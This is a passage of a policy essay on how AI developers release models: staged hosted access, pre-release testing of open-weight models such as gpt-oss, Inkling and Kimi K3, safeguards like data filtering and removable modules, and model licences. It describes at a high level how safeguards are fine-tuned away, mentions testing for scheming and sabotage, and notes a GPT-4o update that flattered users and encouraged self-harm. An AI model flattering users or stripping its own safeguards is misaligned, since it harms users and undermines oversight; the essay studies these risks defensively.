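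Hosted fine-tuning, the most interesting addition, gives users many of the benefits of an open model, such as building a specialised tool for detecting attacks. It also lets the company see what people try to turn the model into. It is riskier than answering queries because training can weaken safeguards. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has a commercial reason to recommend this stage, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

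The company's rule is to choose the most open option the evidence supports at each step. The company acknowledges that it has not yet worked out what evidence should justify the next step, how to treat uncertainty, when to pause or how to measure whether society is ready. Until it does, two reasonable people could apply the rule to the same model and reach opposite decisions. The company has already published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, after tests suggested they added little to the risk from existing open models.

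These gaps matter most at the last step, the open release of the weights. Users of a hosted model know that the company can monitor them, so the most careful attackers may wait until they can download the weights. If they do, a period of hosted access with little detected misuse would make open release look safer than it is.

### Leaks, rivals and stages that never stop

The chosen group's head start can end early if an outsider gains access. CSIS's *Who Pays?* mentions reports that people had used Mythos without authorisation. Anthropic can limit the damage by closing an account on a hosted model, but the intruder will still know about any flaws they have found.

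A developer has less control over when rivals release similar models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the Glasswing announcement. In one academic test cited by Mosk, GPT-5.5 built working attacks for 120 of 898 real flaws, compared with 157 for Mythos Preview. OpenAI did, however, restrict risky uses of the public version. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic said it expected many competitors to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

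Commey considers a window useful only if the chosen defenders have their protection in place before attackers obtain an equivalent model and before the public release. Suppose that defenders need two months on average and attackers need 12.6, Commey's baseline, and that each side's chance of finishing is the same every month until it finishes. Defenders then have a 59% chance of meeting the condition with a two-month window and an 84% chance with a six-month window. If a rival's release cut the attackers' average to three months, those chances would fall to 49% and 60%, so extending the window would help much less.

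A staged release may also end in full release whatever the evidence shows. OpenAI never said publicly what test result would have kept the largest GPT-2 private. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that general access to Mythos-level abilities would need safeguards that it had not developed and that, as far as it knew, no one else had either. Fable 5 came out on 9 June. The statement and the release are compatible if Fable's safeguards kept those abilities from the public. But Anthropic's Glasswing announcements contained no measurable condition for a public release, so outsiders could not check whether Fable had met one.

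Hosted stages can at least be reversed. Anthropic has reported a US government directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Who goes first

All 12 launch partners have their headquarters in the United States. Firms in China and Russia could never join, and independent researchers who look for flaws for pay had no access at launch. Mosk found that researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there than they otherwise would have, and about two and a half times as many in other firms' software outside China. This spread some of the benefit to companies without access. A private company's choice of partners therefore also changed where other people could earn a living, though most of the researchers affected had reported few flaws to begin with.

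Some favouritism is hard to avoid, because a flaw in Windows or Linux affects far more people than one in an obscure program. Giving the makers of widely used software early access protects everyone who installs their patches, including people in excluded countries. The case for early access is weaker when it mainly protects the partner's own network. R Street, an American think tank, argues that the longer banks, hospitals and utilities wait for the best tools, the longer they stay vulnerable. Anthropic partly met this objection when it expanded access in June, about two months after the launch.

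Less exclusive designs were available. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) had proposed that developers block requests for risky cyber work from most users but allow them from authorised ones, including academics and researchers in bug bounty programmes, so a person could qualify without working for a large company. CEPA, another think tank, describes a tiered programme at OpenAI for vetted defenders, and Anthropic's October programme also takes applications.

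Letting defenders apply for early access is fairer than inviting them, but the developer still decides who counts as a defender, and the applicants may include its own customers, investors and competitors. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over Glasswing's larger projects. Letting such a body choose who gets early access would remove most of that conflict of interest, as long as it could decide before the head start ran out.

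## Publishing model weights: tests before release and safeguards that last

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer decide who uses them, so it has to investigate the risks before release. After release, it can rely only on safeguards that attackers can't easily train out of the weights.

### From LLaMA to Kimi K3

When Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023, it offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted the files online for anyone to download. Unlike NIH with its genetic data, Meta had little control over the people it approved. In July 2023 it stopped choosing its users and released Llama 2 to researchers and businesses under a licence that forbade some uses.

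DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. A former US State Department official recalls in Just Security that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, examined R1 within a week of its release. The results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. Publishing them promptly could have warned users, but it would have been too late to affect DeepSeek's decision to release the model.

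Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that Meta released its Llama 4 models that year without a public assessment against its own safety framework. They found no commonly adopted standard for such releases, so one company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, OpenAI had tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could.

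On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service and promised on its Kimi website to publish the weights by 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 1,800 times as many as the largest GPT-2. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 still trailed the best closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On 23 July the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published a joint test of K3's hacking abilities. 凤凰网科技's *Kimi K3正式开源* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Moonshot released the weights late on 27 July, along with a technical report on the model's training.

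The two institutes had no power to stop Moonshot, which had political encouragement to go ahead. Chinese President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a 2026 conference in Shanghai, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

### Testing the model an attacker would have

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, and many add separate filters that check requests and answers. Someone who has downloaded the model can leave the filters off and fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have altered thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Users sometimes weaken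 a model's refusals by accident when they fine-tune it for a harmless purpose.

A refusal rate therefore describes the model that the developer publishes, which may behave very differently from the one an attacker uses. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam, an open-weight model, refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. A business choosing a chatbot would want to know this. Someone worried about biological weapons would learn more from testing a copy of Beam that no longer refused anything. (Reflection AI also ran separate tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks.)

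*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same point: a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning. Testers then need to measure what the altered model can do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main methods:

- Automated tests give the model questions or tasks, such as 322 questions by virologists about practical laboratory work.
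- In expert red-teaming, specialists try to obtain dangerous help from the model.
- Human uplift trials compare people who have the model with people who don't.

Automated tests are easy to repeat on every altered version, but they don't capture the back-and-forth of a real attempt. Uplift trials come closer but require recruiting people and giving them time to work. Testers often reveal too little about their methods for outsiders to judge the results.

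### OpenAI's attack on its own model

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI attacked gpt-oss-120b before publishing it. The imagined attacker had technical skill, specialist data and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, and found that this need not damage its other abilities. They then trained it to be better at biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and specialist questions, including some where it had to find errors that another model had inserted into laboratory procedures. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles from security competitions.

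A model's refusal to answer can be misleading about what it is able to do. In one biology test, the released model scored zero on long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. The altered model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, a task closer to the practical work at which many beginners fail.

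OpenAI also compared the altered model with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create a known threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser.

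The hacking training achieved very little. The model improved slightly on professional-level challenges, by an amount that could have been chance. In simulated computer networks, every model failed unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, which extra hacking practice did not fix. Within a year, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network, so we can infer little about later models from this result.

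According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI examined whether an attacker could alter the model to reach the company's "High" capability level, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. Its internal safety group concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" in biology, chemistry or hacking. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the altered model's level.

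Wallace and colleagues did not give other open models the same malicious training, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss would add to what those models can already do. But they may have underestimated what a more capable attacker could do with gpt-oss, because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The comparison with other open models is therefore more reassuring than the worst-case estimate.

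### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Thinking Machines used a similar approach before it published Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its own staff tested what the models knew about weapons and hacking and whether the models could apply that knowledge. The staff also tested for many other kinds of misuse, and compared the models' responses to harmful and similar-looking harmless prompts in 17 languages, using text, images and audio.

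Four outside organisations had early access to the model. Scale AI looked for general misuse, while Handshake AI examined how the model treated vulnerable users, including children and people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tested whether the model would help with weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for behaviour such as scheming and sabotage, which could make a model dangerous even if its user meant no harm.

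| | gpt-oss | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained away | Yes | Yes |
| Extra training in dangerous subjects | Biology and hacking | None described |
| Outside testers | SecureBio, on biology | Four organisations, on a wider range of harms |
| Comparison | Three named open models and o3 | Existing open-weight models |
| Scores published with the argument | Yes | No |

The altered versions of Inkling gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models do. But Thinking Machines describes training them only to comply, so this was a weaker attack than OpenAI's. It shows what the model could already do once it stopped refusing, but not what a well-funded, patient attacker could teach it. Inkling's outside testing was broader than OpenAI's. Ideally a developer would combine an attack as strong as OpenAI's with outside testing as broad as Inkling's, and publish the scores so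 that readers could judge whether "comparable" was a fair description.

### When many small steps add up

Both companies relied heavily on marginal risk. The argument is reasonable for one release, but its weakness becomes clear over several.

Suppose a score of 80 on some test indicates serious danger, and the best open model scores 60. Developers agree to publish a new model only if it scores no more than 5 points above the best one already available. Open models could reach 80 after four releases, all of which met the standard. The four models could come from four different companies, none of which would feel responsible for the total increase. Wallace and colleagues give this warning themselves, and say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

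The result also depends on which existing models count as substitutes. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared K3 with GLM-5.2, the best open model for hacking in June, and with leading American models. K3 scored 32% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. In a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack took 32 steps, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, K3 step 17, and the most capable American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would usually be harder to attack.

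K3 was therefore a substantial advance on any other open model but well behind the closed ones. For an attacker whom closed providers would refuse, the comparison with GLM-5.2 is more relevant. The institutes tested the closed models with their outer safeguards turned off, which ordinary customers cannot do, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks even with its weights unaltered. The release could be said to add little only if closed models were substitutes for K3.

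Open models are also catching up. Their lag of four to seven months in hacking is shorter than the six to ten months that UK AISI measured for earlier open models. If each new open model becomes the baseline for judging the next, the permitted risk will rise about as fast as the technology improves.

An absolute limit would prevent this gradual increase. OpenAI applied one to gpt-oss by also checking whether the altered model reached "High". Thinking Machines described no such limit for Inkling. If one careless developer publishes a model above the limit, other developers' restraint achieves less. But a limit that only some developers observe can still delay the first dangerous release, which is probably its main value.

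Test scores can also miss an increase in access. Few people own the hardware to run a model as large as K3. If somebody later published a small model with the same scores, open models would be no more capable than before, but many more people could use those capabilities. Thinking Machines says it considered accessibility and ease of customisation for this reason, and Wallace and colleagues list ease of use among the factors their scores leave out.

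### Leaving hazardous material out of training

A developer can try to keep a model from learning the answers to dangerous questions, instead of teaching it to refuse them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch. They used a keyword list to flag documents that might contain hazardous biology. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. In another, they used a small language model to read the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

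The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered model on questions about hazardous biology, but about as well on tests of common sense, reading and other academic subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text that had been removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps.

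This is a large improvement but may not deter a determined attacker. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost roughly $100 at typical rental prices. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be a greater obstacle, because the research dataset they used, together with its tests, reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make. That dataset contained fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material, which would be harder to collect.

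Filtering also does not prevent a model from using information that someone supplies later. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a scientific abstract containing the answer. An attacker could therefore try to get around filtering by giving the model a search tool. This might not help a novice much, since someone who can find the right paper can also read it. But a capable model could explain and combine papers that the novice would not understand alone.

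The experiment used small models and multiple-choice questions, which do not show whether anyone could carry out an attack. Filtering also appears to work better for specific facts than for general tendencies. When other researchers removed abusive text, some of their models became easier to trick into harmful behaviour, possibly because they had learned less about what to avoid.

OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It filtered out some hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related datasets, but the model still did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Casper and colleagues suggest that the details of filtering may matter, but companies publish too little about their methods for a proper comparison. Halving a dataset is also much weaker than removing a subject, because a model may learn the same fact from the documents that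 remain.

Evo 2 is a model trained on genomes, but its developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examines whether someone could undo this by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version on such viruses. The tests measure how well Evo 2 models viral genomes and predicts the effects of mutations and the severity of the disease a virus causes. They also check whether the model's internal activity already contains useful information that its normal output does not reveal. Casper and colleagues count this paper among the studies in which filtering did not produce a durable safeguard.

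Part of the difference from *Deep Ignorance* may come from how easily an attacker can get the data that was filtered out. An attacker needs experts to assemble good text on biological weapons, but many viral genomes are already in public databases. The effect of filtering is therefore likely to last longer if the most dangerous data also stays behind access controls, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose for new results.

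### Tamper resistance and removable modules

Other researchers try to protect a model that already has dangerous knowledge. In tamper-resistant training, they repeatedly simulate an attacker's fine-tuning and adjust the weights to make the attack fail. O'Brien and colleagues did not test a leading version of this method because it was expensive and earlier studies had found serious problems. The method resisted some fine-tuning attacks poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

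They did test a related method called circuit breaking, which disrupts the internal activity that hazardous text produces in a model. It worked well against many adversarial prompts, and it stopped models from using hazardous information supplied with a question. But fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles soon undid it, so even a well-meaning user could remove the protection by accident. Combining it with filtering worked better against several attacks. No combination held up against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the missing information.

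*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method, developed at the technology company AE Studio with researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere. Each model has a shared core and a small module for each sensitive subject. Training on a virology paper always changes the virology module but changes the core only some of the time. Most specialist knowledge should therefore end up in the module, which the developer can later remove.

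Each layer that contains modules adds their outputs to the output of the core:

output = core(x) + m₁·module₁(x) + m₂·module₂(x) + …

Here x is the layer's input, and each m is 1 if the developer keeps that module and 0 if the developer removes it. With four modules, one training run yields 16 combinations of abilities. Training a separate filtered model for each combination would take far more compute.

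The researchers scored what a model still knew about a subject by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to do equally well on it. A score of 1 means that nothing is missing. In an experiment with children's stories, models scored 0.95 on average for topics whose modules were on. One topic scored 0.61 with its module off, close to the 0.65 scored by a model that had never seen stories on that topic. Both scores are this high because general English is enough to predict much of any story.

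The researchers then trained models on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. Removing modules worked about as well as filtering, and both methods removed more as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Modules worked better when half of the training documents had no subject label, with an average score for removed subjects of 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, which left the unlabelled documents in the general training data. Roland and colleagues think that once a module specialises in a subject, it absorbs much of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text.

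A developer could train a model once, publish its weights without the virology module, and host the full version for approved biologists. It would judge the general model once, at release, and keep deciding who may use the virology module. But it would have to guard the module as carefully as the weights of a closed model, because anyone who stole it could add it back to the published weights.

Roland and colleagues suggest the method for open weights but did not test such a release. Their fine-tuning attacks used about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of the number used in *Deep Ignorance*, and neither study matched the spending that OpenAI assumed for an attacker. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant. Some subjects may be impossible to separate, since finding a flaw in software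 is useful for both repairing and attacking it. Companies may also be slow to do the work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that private developers currently have limited incentives to build strong safeguards for open models.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

Kimi K3's launch set off a public argument about open weights in the United States. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, K3 approached the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration had considered taking action against open models. On 24 July Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and many other companies signed a letter opposing restrictions (Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not. Its chief executive,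 Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights.

The two sides agree on more than their argument suggested. Amodei opposes a ban on open weights and calls open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He accepts the signatories' argument that open models give customers more control over their own systems, and agrees that they strengthen competition in at least some uses. Özcan and colleagues found few studies that measure the economic benefits of advanced open models specifically, so the size of those benefits is uncertain. Both sides also have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business.

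The signatories argue that openness may improve safety because many people can find weaknesses and develop safeguards. Good evidence shows that openness helps people find weaknesses. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow refusal training is by studying open weights, and *Deep Ignorance* came with models that others can examine.

Amodei doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and the comparison with open-source software is weaker for repairs. People install a software patch for its protection, but someone misusing a model has good reason to keep the unpatched copy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, after people found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn downloaded copies of gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month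 when Casper and colleagues checked.

The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace, but argue that closed models can also fail or suffer breaches in ways outsiders cannot see. The reported unauthorised use of Mythos supports their point about closed models. Neither side has good figures for how much misuse goes unnoticed, and for open models such figures may be impossible to collect.

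They disagree more clearly about defence. The signatories say that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. Hugging Face's security team had to turn to an open model after commercial ones refused to analyse an attack, which supports this view. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers. Project Glasswing's backlog of unpatched flaws gives him some support, because an open model that could find the same flaws would have been available to attackers before defenders had fixed them. Whether open weights help defenders more than attackers therefore depends partly on how fast defenders can repair their systems, and publishing or withholding weights will not settle that.

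Amodei is most worried about biology. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. Even Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into production, was a huge undertaking. The letter's argument about defenders concerns cybersecurity and does not address this imbalance in biology.

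His argument that defence is slow is well supported, because nobody can distribute a vaccine to billions of people as quickly as a software update. The evidence about attackers is weaker. OpenAI's altered model still fell short of experts at correcting laboratory procedures in 2025, but that was an early model and a written test. The assessment that UK AISI and CAISI published before K3's release covered only hacking. His fear is a reasonable basis for testing future models, but these tests do not show that an open model can already do what he describes.

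Amodei wants mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The signatories also favour rigorous testing, but they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warn against restricting open models too early. Waiting for demonstrated harm is more defensible with a hosted model, because the provider can respond when harm occurs. With open weights, the evidence would come after the developer had lost control of the model, which seems a strong reason to require testing first. The rule would still depend on tests that Wallace and colleagues call noisy, and Amodei acknowledges that it would have to apply worldwide, including in China. In July two governments tested a Chinese model and published the results within a week of its launch, but Moonshot was free to ignore the findings.

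## Licences that restrict use

A developer who publishes a model's weights can still attach conditions to them. A licence gives people permission to copy, change and share a work, and some AI licences also list purposes for which nobody may use the model. The developer writes the list once, at release, but users nearly always have to judge for themselves whether each planned use is allowed.

### What the clauses require

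Many developers publish models under permissive licences written for ordinary software, such as MIT and Apache 2.0. These allow almost any use, as long as people who share the work keep its copyright and licence notices. A Responsible AI License, or RAIL, gives similarly broad permission but adds a list of forbidden uses. BigScience (2022), the research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM, wrote one called Open RAIL-M that any developer can adopt. Some companies write their own licences instead, such as Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024).

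| | Open RAIL-M | Llama 3.2 | MIT and Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Irrevocable right to copy, change and share | Limited, non-transferable right to do the same | Right to copy, change and share |
| Forbidden purposes | 13, in an attachment | A separate acceptable use policy | None |
| Duty when sharing | Pass the restrictions on as enforceable terms | Include the agreement and display "Built with Llama" | Keep the licence and copyright notices |
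| After a breach | No general right to end the licence | Meta may end the licence, and the user must then delete the model | Only the rules on notices can be broken |

Open RAIL-M forbids 13 uses, including harassing people and making fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights. Some of the bans are very broad. Nobody may use the model to give medical advice, however good, or to predict for the police who will commit a crime. The list does not mention weapons or war. A later version for image models such as Stable Diffusion kept the ban on harassment. It dropped the ban on impersonating people without their consent and the duty to label machine-made content, though both seem more relevant to image generators than to almost any other kind of model.

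Meta's policy for Llama 3 forbids military uses, according to RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore. The Llama licence also protects Meta's commercial interests. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.2 came out must ask Meta for separate permission, which Meta can refuse.

BigScience wanted its restrictions to apply to every later version of a model. Its licence defines derivatives to include fine-tuned copies and new models trained to imitate the original's output. Anyone who shares a derivative may choose a different licence for it but must include the same restrictions.

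Open RAIL-M is weaker on what happens after a breach. It reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but a developer normally can't do that to a copy on someone else's computer. BigCode, a related project that publishes code-writing models, changed its own licence so that obeying the restrictions is "a condition to the grants". *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) explains that, in American courts, a user who ignores a condition of a copyright licence may be infringing the copyright, whereas a user who breaks a promise has at most broken a contract.

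### Why developers adopt them

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed using licences to give ethical guidelines legal force. Developers and others with a stake in a system, such as those who create its data, could limit reuse of their work according to their own views of how it should be used. These limits would complement legislation and could draw on what the developer knows about the system. For example, if a company had tested a diagnostic model only on adults, its licence could forbid using the model on children.

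Use restrictions spread quickly at first. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) found that the share of model repositories on Hugging Face with an OpenRAIL licence rose from 0.54% in late September 2022 to 9.81% four months later. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) counted about 40,000 repositories with behavioural restrictions by the end of 2023. It also compared 77 clauses from seven licences and found that almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law.

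In the latest count, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) found that almost 650,000 of the 1.7 million models on Hugging Face had a licence. About 12.1% of those licences, covering nearly 80,000 models, restricted behaviour, while 61.5% were open-source. Another count from spring 2025 found AI-specific licences on 19% of licensed models, a higher share probably because it used a wider definition. McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as growing, and the number of models has clearly grown. But they also cite a share of over 20% around the end of 2023, so restrictive licences may have become less common relative to permissive ones since then.

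Developers also appear to restrict the harms they find easiest to imagine. McDuff and colleagues ran a website where people could assemble a licence from 10 compulsory clauses and 15 optional ones. Users created 308 licences in 14 months, often choosing clauses about fake news and less often those about warfare, injury or death. McDuff and colleagues suggest that users thought a model that generates text was unlikely to lead to such outcomes.

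### How restrictions get lost

Suppose a research group publishes a language model under Open RAIL-M. A start-up fine-tunes it on doctors' notes and publishes the result, which a software company builds into an app that tells people what their symptoms mean. If the start-up has passed on the licence's restrictions, the company can see that they forbid its app. But if the start-up has labelled its model "MIT", the company won't see the restrictions unless it traces the model back to the original.

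Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, measured how often licences change in this way. They collected licence information for 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face. They then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for the more popular models and found 136,375 repositories whose code ran one of them. At each step from dataset to model to software, they checked whether the later licence conflicted with the earlier one. The table compares their rules with those the European Commission uses in its licence-checking tool.

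| Step | Links checked | Conflicts under their rules | Conflicts under EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 79,667 | 17.5% | 12.1% |
| Model to application | 362,424 | 35.5% | 3.2% |
| Dataset to application | 204,307 | 25.0% | 8.6% |

Most restrictions disappeared between model and application. Where a model had an AI-specific licence, only 0.4% of the linked application licences were also AI-specific. The switch from an AI-specific licence to a permissive one accounted for 84.9% of all conflicts at this step.

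The two sets of rules give such different results because the EU's rules do not cover AI-specific restrictions. Jewitt and colleagues added a rule that an application must include the original model's terms, even if its own code has another licence. That is a reasonable reading of the licences, but it probably makes 35.5% too high as an estimate of actual breaches. Many programs simply download the model from Hugging Face when someone runs them, so the programmer has not shared the weights, and the user may still be able to find the licence where the weights are hosted. The 0.4% figure is better evidence that people who read only the application's licence will rarely learn of the restrictions.

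Much of this looks like carelessness. Jewitt and colleagues found that developers could have fixed 86.4% of the conflicts in applications by choosing a different licence. They suggest that many developers treat a model like any other software and use a permissive licence out of habit.

The same thing happens when people make new models from old ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about 2 million models on Hugging Face, compared the licences of models with those of their derivatives. When the licence changed, it more often moved from Llama, Gemma or OpenRAIL terms towards permissive or other open-source ones than in the opposite direction. (Gemma is Google's family of open-weight models.)

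Records are also poor at the start of the chain. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) audited 1,858 datasets in 44 collections that developers use to fine-tune language models. It found that popular hosting sites omitted more than 70% of the licences, and that more than half of those they did give were wrong. A developer who wanted to obey every restriction on their training data would often have had to find the original terms by hand.

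### Can anyone enforce the terms?

Copyright is the strongest basis for a licence because it binds everyone, including people who never agreed to any terms. Copying a protected work without permission is normally an infringement, and the licence gives that permission. But Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects a model's weights. American copyright requires a human author. Developers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers. The law also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably a long procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

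A developer could reply that copyright protects the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, which hardly anyone can read either. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler produces the ones and zeros from code written by a person, while nobody wrote the weights. The developer might also claim copyright in the training data as a collection, but most developers gathered it automatically and own little of it. The software that runs a model is easier to protect, but users can switch to other software that does the same job. No court had tested these arguments on a model licence when Henderson and Lemley wrote. They discuss American law, though they cite scholars who have raised similar doubts about Canada and the European Union.

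Without copyright, a developer has to rely mainly on contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who downloads Llama from Meta's official page must click to accept the terms, but someone who gets a copy elsewhere may never see them. The Llama licence treats using the model as acceptance, but most American courts want evidence that a user had reasonable notice of the terms. If the start-up in the earlier example removed the restrictions, the research group might have a claim against it for breaking its promise. The group would have a much weaker claim against the app company, which made no such promise.

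Federal copyright law can also override a contract that would recreate copyright where none exists. Courts disagree about when this happens. In 1996 one appeals court upheld terms that came inside a software box and limited commercial use of a database. In 2022 another refused to let Genius, a song-lyrics website, use its terms to stop Google from copying lyrics that Genius didn't own. Henderson and Lemley think bans on harmful uses have a better chance in court than bans on building a competing model. A ban on impersonation, for instance, is more about privacy than copying.

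Even a valid restriction needs somebody who can enforce it. Open RAIL-M requires developers to pass on its restrictions as an "enforceable provision", but Mitchell (2023), a lawyer who writes about software licences, asks in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* who should enforce them. Suppose another company improves a BigScience model, and a stranger uses the improved version to harass someone online. Mitchell could not tell from the text whether the victim or BigScience could sue the stranger, or whether the company had to. A stronger licence could let victims enforce the restrictions and require developers to report suspected violations to whoever supplied the model.

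The developer also has to find out about the misuse. McDuff and colleagues point out that software can detect whether a program includes a particular model, but this reveals little about how people use the model. For now, developers depend largely on complaints. Hidden marks in a model's output might eventually help, but a university laboratory that publishes a model will rarely have the staff to look for violations.

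Some companies may not want a court to decide whether their licence terms are enforceable. AI developers have trained models on material from websites whose terms forbid automated copying, so a ruling that strengthened such terms could help the websites sue them. Harmful users may also have too little money to make a lawsuit worthwhile. As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer who had gone to court to enforce responsible-use terms, even though people were openly using image models to make sexual pictures of others without consent. Meta sent copyright notices in 2023 to sites hosting the leaked LLaMA weights, but gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the notices.

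Public authorities can act against misuse without relying on a licence. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that used altered open models to make such pictures. The suit relied on a California business law, so it did not depend on whether anyone owned the weights or had accepted a licence.

### The ChatBIT case

ChatBIT, a Chinese military tool, raised several of these problems at once. Its makers described it in a June 2024 paper and, according to The Decoder, built it by fine-tuning a Llama model on 100,000 military dialogues.

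Meta said this broke its terms, but it isn't entirely clear which terms applied. The Decoder identifies the model as Llama-13B, while the Reuters story printed in the Ghanaian Times, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, identifies it as Llama 2 13B. Llama-13B's weights leaked, while Llama 2 13B came with an acceptable use policy. The researchers may have accepted Meta's terms or taken a copy from someone who had ignored them.

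If the researchers did accept the terms, which is the best case for Meta, a licence like the one for Llama 3.2 would let Meta end their permission and tell them to delete the model, but Meta could not check whether they had. It could sue in California, where the licence requires all disputes to be heard, but a Californian judgment would have little effect on an institute of the Chinese army. The breach came to light only because the researchers published a paper about it, and a military that kept its work secret would probably have gone unnoticed.

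Few users are harder to restrain with a licence than a foreign army. A European drone company has investors and customers and can be sued, so we can infer little about its behaviour from the army's failure to obey. The company might well choose a model with no military restriction rather than risk breaching a licence.

On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to US defence agencies and their contractors. Meta was entitled to do this because whoever writes a restriction can usually waive it. But the case also raised a question of legitimacy, because a private company had decided that the ban on military use would depend partly on whose military it was.

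### Should an open licence allow every use?

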